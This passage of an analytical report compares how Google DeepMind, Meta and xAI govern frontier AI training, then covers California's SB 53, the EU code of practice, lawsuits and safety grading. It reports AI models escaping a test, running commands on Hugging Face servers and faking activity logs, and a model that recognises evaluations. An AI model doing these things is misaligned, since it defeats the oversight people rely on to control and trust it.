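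2. **Who could say no?** Executives could refuse the safety team's requests for chips. The safety team had no matching right to refuse a training run, and the power to pause one after a severe alert came only after the 2026 breach.
3. **Did they?** Executives did, repeatedly. Safety researchers resigned, signed letters and spoke to reporters, but there is no public record of a run that stopped because one of them refused to approve it.
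4. **What did it cost?** Employees who spoke out risked their jobs and, at OpenAI until 2024, their shares. Anthropic's transfers took well over 100 people from the teams that build its models, which may be the largest cost that either company has accepted in this area.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** Accidents explain the summer's pauses better than pressure from staff does. Anthropic may also have moved its engineers because it could not sell its next models without better safeguards. Transfers that continue after the launches resume would be evidence against that explanation.

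## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: oversight inside founder-controlled companies

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can each choose most of their company's directors, though neither is known to have used that power to slow a model. Google, Meta and xAI have no such body. Their safety staff answer to executives, and at each company one or two founders have enough votes to choose the board. If such bodies change what labs do, these three companies should scale or release models differently from OpenAI and Anthropic.

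### Who controls the votes

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and a regulatory filing from before the purchase showed that Elon Musk had about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes with 42 per cent of its shares.

Founders usually keep this control through shares that carry ten votes each. If a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 87, with one vote each, the founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60 per cent. This is roughly Zuckerberg's position. A director could argue and vote against a training run that Zuckerberg wanted, but Zuckerberg could replace that director.

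Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives, so nobody has authority over the person who makes the final decision. Alphabet has one more layer of oversight, because Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 and Sundar Pichai runs the company. In principle the founders could make him slow down, but Brin has pushed for speed. In February 2025 The New York Times reported a memo in which he told staff working on Google's Gemini models that the final race to artificial general intelligence was on, and recommended a 60-hour week.

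Google DeepMind's leaders plan the training runs, but Alphabet decides how much to spend on chips and data centres, and Google's search and cloud businesses need the same machines. The lab's leaders could therefore postpone a run more easily than enlarge one, but they could not delay a run for long if Alphabet wanted it to go ahead.

xAI once had a legal form similar to Anthropic's. Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with a duty to consider society as well as shareholders. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. More than a year passed before the public learned of the change, which suggests how little the status had meant to outsiders.

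### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders wanted an outside check, so when they sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board. They later spent years negotiating for legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and DeepMind's work came under a review council made up mostly of Google executives.

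DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. The lab lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Even if the founders had won legal independence, DeepMind would still have depended on Google for money and computing, much as OpenAI's nonprofit board depended on Microsoft in 2023. But DeepMind's directors could have refused a training run without risking dismissal by Google.

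The lab now relies on internal councils. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which senior managers chaired at the time. Legg has the expertise that critics say Anthropic's trustees lack. However, both councils advise the company's managers, and neither has a known right to overrule them.

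### Google's framework and further training

In May 2024, Google became the third frontier company to adopt a safety framework. Google DeepMind lists three later versions, most recently version 3.1 from April 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for helping with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1 added lower levels for some of these risks. An alert threshold warns that a model may soon reach a critical level.

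The framework sets stricter conditions for releasing a model than for training it. If a model in training becomes able to help people with few resources make a biological weapon, Google cannot release it to the public until it has built and tested safeguards and written a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must then agree. Google can keep training the model without taking any of these steps, because its safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development".

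Only the security condition also applies to training. For this model, Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But it may continue if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Weaker security at those companies therefore makes the condition easier for Google to meet.

The first version was clearer about halting. It said Google would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a test threshold before the safeguards were ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted version 3.0, from September 2025, among eight company policies with conditions for halting development. In version 3.1, the condition on development amounts to adequate security, as judged by Google.

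The rules for AI research are stricter about internal use. If a model reaches a critical level in this area, Google must also accept the remaining risk before any high-risk use inside the company, though not before training the model further. A model reaches the first level once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past, so the level can't prevent that acceleration. It reaches the next level when it can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends very strong security at that point, but adds that the whole industry must adopt it.

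Google describes who enforces all this in a single paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in an independent newsletter, describes the new version as an improvement overall but calls its governance section "thin" and finds little outside accountability. Outside scrutiny can make a difference. Researchers who reviewed a public safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme found new problems that limited the case's use for decisions.

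In Google's defence, its framework makes few promises that it would later have to withdraw or reinterpret. OpenAI promised a halt and Anthropic a pause, and both kept training in ways that few early readers of those promises would have expected. Google's more modest rule is easier to keep, but even full compliance would rarely delay a training run.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing safety results, although it had committed to openness. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Gemini's head of product said the company considered the release "experimental".

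At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised public transparency about its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British government's AI institute for testing. Google did not answer the magazine's direct questions about the institute's role in testing this model, but said that it had tested the model internally.

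About three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page model card, which gave outsiders little to check. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report when the final version of the model came out. Length is a crude measure, but Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models that spring had 122 pages, 36 of them on severe risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

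Labeling the model "experimental" did not reduce any danger, because the public could still use it. The lapse was in disclosure and is not evidence that Google skipped its tests or that the model was dangerous. No training decision depended on it. Google did better that November, publishing a model card and safety results with the public release of Gemini 3, as thezvi notes.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google was more cautious with its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. On September 30, 2026, it offered the model first to people who defend computer systems (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). About two weeks later, it opened the model to developers and businesses worldwide.

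The limited launch has several possible explanations. Google may have restricted Argon because it was better at hacking than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level, according to the model card quoted by ConductAtlas. The launch also came two days after President Trump gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement, according to גינזבורג (2026) in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* on the Israeli news site ynet. Anthropic and OpenAI had also restricted their strongest hacking models, so an unrestricted launch would have stood out.

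Argon was months late by then. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that mentioned the delays alongside a change of leadership at DeepMind and Google's wish to regain ground on its rivals. Those circumstances do not suggest that Google held the model back for safety, and Google would have had good reason to say so if it had.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that Argon was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating the process as a whole. That would put the model below Google's first critical level for AI research, which requires a substantial acceleration. The judgement has commercial consequences, because reaching that level would trigger stricter rules for Google's own use of the model.

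Readers of the framework can't tell who had to approve the launch, because the "governance function" could be one of DeepMind's councils, a committee elsewhere in Google or a single executive. A named body would risk its reputation by approving a dangerous model, and outsiders could ask whether its members' pay depended on the launch.

Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon than it first did about Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on October 13, describes the company's approach to safety and security. The safety report is more than 90 pages long and covers misuse, loss of control, alignment and independent external testing. No trust or foundation required Google to publish this information, so a lab can be fairly open without one.

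### Meta's promise to stop

Meta's written commitments went further than Google's. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not reduce the danger. This promise is one of the plainest of its kind, and it applies to training as well as release.

However, it would rarely take effect. METR quotes Meta's definition, under which a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that could help an attacker shut down a power grid, Meta could train one with the same ability and argue that it enabled nothing new. A company that trails its rivals would therefore seldom cross the threshold. The framework also covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that greatly sped up Meta's own AI research would not have triggered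 it.

Meta updated its rules in April 2026 under a new name, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and added loss of control to the risks it assesses. At the same time, it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Before the launch, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta investigated, found early signs that test recognition affected a small number of alignment tests, and decided that this was no reason to hold back the release.

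The decision may have been right, since Meta found no effect on its tests for dangerous abilities. But Meta made the decision itself, and it wanted to launch the model. Meta also kept Muse Spark's weights private, after years of publishing those of its main models. This makes misuse easier to control, because a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, but it also keeps Meta's methods from competitors, so the change is weak evidence of caution.

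### xAI's limits on behaviour

Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked every lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He founded xAI the same month, and his support for a pause did not limit the company. He may have believed that a pause was worthwhile only if every lab joined, an argument Anthropic also came to make.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a full version in August, after missing its own deadline in May. The full version was one of four policies, among the twelve that METR compared, with no conditions for halting development. It did set conditions for releasing a model. One was that the model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests for certain kinds of dangerous help. Another was that it should lie less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to do so.

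These limits apply to a model's behavior, whereas most companies' thresholds apply to its capabilities. A more capable model can pass them as easily as a weaker one, provided xAI trains it to refuse. The limits could delay a launch until the refusals improve, but they give xAI no reason to postpone a larger training run. Someone who stole the model could also train it to stop refusing.

xAI tested its commitment to safety reporting with Grok 4, which it released on July 9, 2025, without a safety report. It published one about six weeks later, twice the delay that Google had allowed itself in the spring. Its reporting has since become broader. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation under a renamed Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI has therefore begun to measure dangerous abilities more widely, which a rule about training would need,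 but measuring an ability does not commit the company to stop when it finds one.

### Comparing labs with and without special structures

The companies differ most clearly in whether they have disclosed pauses in training. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in August 2026 that they had paused some training, and Anthropic later postponed a pretraining run. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have disclosed a safety pause in training that year. Employees of Google and Meta did sign the July letter about pacing. According to Axios, its signers acknowledged that competition kept any lab from slowing down alone.

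If a lab's structure had no bearing on pauses and any two of the five labs were equally likely to disclose one, the chance that the two would be OpenAI and Anthropic is one in ten, since there are ten possible pairs. The pattern is suggestive, but crediting the structures would be a mistake. Both summer pauses followed accidents in which the companies' own models had entered real computer systems, and neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is known to have asked for a pause.

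Founders who worry about AI are more likely to set up an unusual governance structure and more likely to pause scaling. Their worry would then explain both the structure and the pause, and removing the structure would change little until new leaders took over. The study of banks' risk officers had the same problem.

The comparison is weaker still because the companies face different pressure to disclose a pause. Hugging Face had already reported an attack when OpenAI explained its part in it, so OpenAI had to say something about its response. A pause at Google could go unnoticed among the costs of its search, cloud and video businesses. If Google, Meta and xAI had all paused, and each had an independent 30 per cent chance of telling the public, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of them did. Google is reticent about its training data too. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency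 Report* gives it no credit for disclosing the main sources of its new human-made training data or what it pays for licensed data.

The companies also face different pressures. Google and Meta can pay for a long delay out of advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic need sales and investors to pay for their computing. On money alone, the labs without special governance structures should find it easier to slow down. But a lab that is behind has more reason to scale quickly, and less reason to fear a model that can only do what other labs' released models already can.

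Releases allow a fairer comparison, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched models with strong hacking abilities within six months of each other. All three limited access at first. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for about two months, and Google kept Argon from most customers for about two weeks. The models differed, and other companies' defences had changed by autumn, so the gap is weak evidence of which company was more careful. All three faced a visible danger and a government that was paying attention, which probably explain the restrictions better than how each company chooses its directors.

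### The five questions

1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** Yes, at all three by 2025. Google's current rule makes further training depend on security alone. Meta promised to stop development in extreme cases, and xAI's 2025 framework set no condition for stopping.
2. **Who could say no?** Executives could, and behind them the founders who control the votes. Google requires an internal body to approve the release of a model that reaches a critical level, but does not name it in the framework. No independent body can overrule the controllers.
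3. **Did they?** Google limited Argon's first release. There is no public record of anyone at the three companies refusing a training run because it was too dangerous.
4. **What did it cost?** Google gave up about two weeks of general sales of Argon. The late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 brought criticism, but neither company withdrew its model while it finished the paperwork.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** Government attention and rivals' example may explain Argon's limited launch. The lack of disclosed pauses could mean that these labs never paused, that they had no comparable accident, or that they kept quiet.

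## Published frameworks under law and outside scrutiny

Nobody inside Google, Meta or xAI can overrule the founders who control the votes, so any firm check on those companies must come from outside. Until 2026, outsiders could do little more than complain when a lab ignored its own safety framework. California now fines the largest developers for ignoring their frameworks, and European rules are similar. Independent groups also grade the companies' documents and promises.

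### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months;
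- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
- avoid misleading the public about whether they follow the framework.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but each company decides what to promise on each. The company must describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, but the law does not require a review before training. A company can comply fully with the law even if its framework never mentions stopping a training run.

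*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that this is deliberate. The legislature trusted companies to design their own precautions and wanted evidence that could inform later laws. New York and Illinois have since passed laws built on the same elements, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

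If a framework contains a rule about training, such as OpenAI's instruction to halt development of a Critical model, SB 53 gives that rule some legal force. But a company may change its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a rule and start the training run it had forbidden before telling the public. The pledge model described earlier predicted that a law of this kind would prevent open breaches but leave amendments as attractive as before. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported that outside reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This fits the prediction, though competition could have produced the same retreat without any law.

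The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. The law does not let anyone order a company to stop training.

The law may do more for safety staff, because it protects employees who report illegal acts and also those who reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act, but the new protection does not cover talking to journalists. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on the pretraining team might not qualify.

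### Models and incidents that the law misses

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, according to Kaplan, so the law's duties do not apply to them even though some advanced the frontier. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, starting in January 2027.

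The law also did not cover the Hugging Face attack. At a hearing in August, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model must be reported only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm must be reported if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

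One category that might have applied requires a company to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs in a test designed to measure hacking rather than provoke deception. The state evidently read the category more narrowly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

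Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an obvious interest in being proved right, but audits would at least have spared investigators from accepting OpenAI's limits on what they could examine. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

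### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. This threshold is a tenth of California's and matches the one Anthropic now recommends. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

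| | California's SB 53 | The EU's code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company publishes it and must follow it | The company gives it to the EU's AI Office and agrees to follow it |
| Report on a new model | Public, by the day of release | To the AI Office, by the day of release |
| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days, for a narrow list of incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; serious cyberattacks can count even if nobody is hurt |
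| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Express power to stop training | None | None |

A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could impose such fines from August 2026.

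The code also comes closer than SB 53 to restricting training. Its signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. However, each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would have difficulty using it against a training run for a model used only inside the company. A company that needs European customers might still cancel a run if it expected the Commission to block the resulting model.

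### Older laws with stronger remedies

Opponents of the labs have had to look for other ways to stop training or testing. In August 2026, a group of states sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it stop the testing that had led to the attack until it met their conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The letter was not an order, and OpenAI had begun stopping those tests in July.

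The lawsuits filed in November could achieve more. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its business practices. Four days earlier, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block further development of the most advanced models (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Both suits rely on a general law against unfair business practices that lets a judge order a company to change its practices. The nonprofits have the harder case because they must persuade a judge to halt a whole industry's research, while the state can point to one attack and the failures behind it.

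Published promises matter in these suits because they can become evidence of deception. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. A lab that makes specific promises therefore takes on a legal risk that a lab with a vague document avoids. Careful lawyers will notice this, so future frameworks may promise less.

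Enforcement also depends on information. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, a state with legal power to demand records knew little more than the public after months of investigation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

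An earlier case shows how hard it is to enforce a loosely worded framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. If a model is rated High and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, the framework requires protections against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

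In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those protections. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

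Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate who later criticised Anthropic, replied that he did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the launch, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks of how well models complete tasks on their own. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group.

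OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* report, it wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied that rating because it "cannot rule out the possibility". It could not measure autonomy definitively either, yet it concluded that the model was not autonomous enough to need the extra protections. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would have needed those protections even under its own reading of its framework.

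OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests, and published the clarification when it released the model. Each step gave the company room to conclude that it could launch the model. Its interpretation may still have been sincere, since protections against a model acting alone make more sense for a model that can act alone for a long time.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty over the release has become public. SB 53's duties apply to the model only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, which outsiders can't confirm. A victory for the Midas Project would not have limited scaling either, because the clause requires protections rather than a halt. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had followed the same clause.

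### What vague wording is worth to a company

A rough calculation can separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of a low fine. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 million by releasing a model a week early without a safeguard that its framework may require, and the chance that the attorney general sues is 30 per cent. If the case goes to court, the chance that the court reads the framework as requiring the safeguard is 50 per cent if the clause is ambiguous and 90 per cent if it is clear.

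| Largest fine | Expected fine, ambiguous clause | Expected fine, clear clause |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, as in SB 53 | $150,000 | $270,000 |
| $10 million, as in the earlier bill | $1.5 million | $2.7 million |
| $600 million, as in the European example | $90 million | $162 million |

The ambiguity cuts the expected fine almost in half in every row. Under SB 53 this hardly matters, because even a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would cost less than a day of waiting. The calculation leaves out embarrassment and counts only one violation, though a court might find several. Still, clearer wording would do little to make SB 53 a deterrent without larger fines, while the European fine would deter this company even with the clause's current wording.

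Clear wording would also give employees and directors something definite to insist on before a launch. OpenAI could have stated which tests measure long-range autonomy, what score counts, and what happens if the result is inconclusive. The rule for inconclusive results matters most, because they are common and the company that wants to launch will usually be the one interpreting them.

### Grading the companies

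METR's 2025 comparison is one of three studies that compare the companies directly. It looked for elements shared by twelve published frameworks and found conditions for halting development in eight of them. It also compared other elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and the timing of tests. It did not measure whether companies followed their frameworks.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public evidence to score the conduct of 16 companies that had made voluntary promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The promises covered subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent and Google at 77 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged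 74 per cent, while most of the others scored 50 per cent or less.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means that the study found no public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but says nothing publicly about it would also score zero. This gap in the evidence is especially unfortunate because security is the condition most likely to delay training under several frameworks. None of the White House commitments required a company to slow or stop training, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a company would do so.

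In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers give companies letter grades in areas such as risk assessment and governance. The index covers nine companies, according to KQED. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but its reviewers' low grades broadly match METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report.

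### Why a good grade says little about decisions

All three studies depend heavily on what companies publish, and a company can publish a great deal without changing its training schedule. Writing another document is usually the easiest way to raise a grade, so a company that cares mainly about its reputation will do that first. Decoupling would therefore appear to a grader as more published documents.

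A checklist can also miss the most important change. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause but kept a duty to delay development in two unlikely situations, so someone checking only whether a framework contains a condition for halting development could answer yes for both the old and new versions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed that companies had weakened such commitments, but Anthropic ranked first overall because the grade also covers many other things.

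The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in summer 2026, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Four days after Axios reported the results, OpenAI models that had escaped from one of the company's own tests were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The reviewers could see how many kinds of test OpenAI ran, but they could not see the alert that staff had dismissed in June.

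The grades may still be informative. Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored highest in the White House study and ranked near the top of the index, were also the only two companies to disclose pauses in training that summer. But both the grades and the disclosures depend on openness, so they may match only because these two companies tell the public more. Google DeepMind received the same C as OpenAI but disclosed no pause.

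A study of scaling decisions would start from a list of planned training runs and the dangers known at the time, then count how many runs the company delayed, shrank or cancelled. Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires companies to publish such a list. The confidential summaries that California collects come closest, but they cover internal use of models rather than training, and SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests.

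### The five questions

1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** Yes. SB 53 took effect a month before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and half a year before the Hugging Face attack. But each company writes the framework that the state enforces, and can amend it before the public hears of the change.
2. **Who could say no?** California's attorney general can seek fines, and the European Commission can keep a model off the European market. Neither has an express power over training. A judge could order a halt under older laws, if one of the November lawsuits succeeds.
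3. **Did they?** There is no public record of a fine or order under SB 53 or the AI Act that stopped or delayed a training run.
4. **What did it cost?** OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without any known delay or penalty. Poor grades have brought bad publicity, but no company is known to have postponed a run because of one.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** Companies may publish fuller reports because customers, investors and recruits want them. California may also have investigated the Codex release in private and found no violation, which would mean that the clause was as weak as OpenAI's reading made it.
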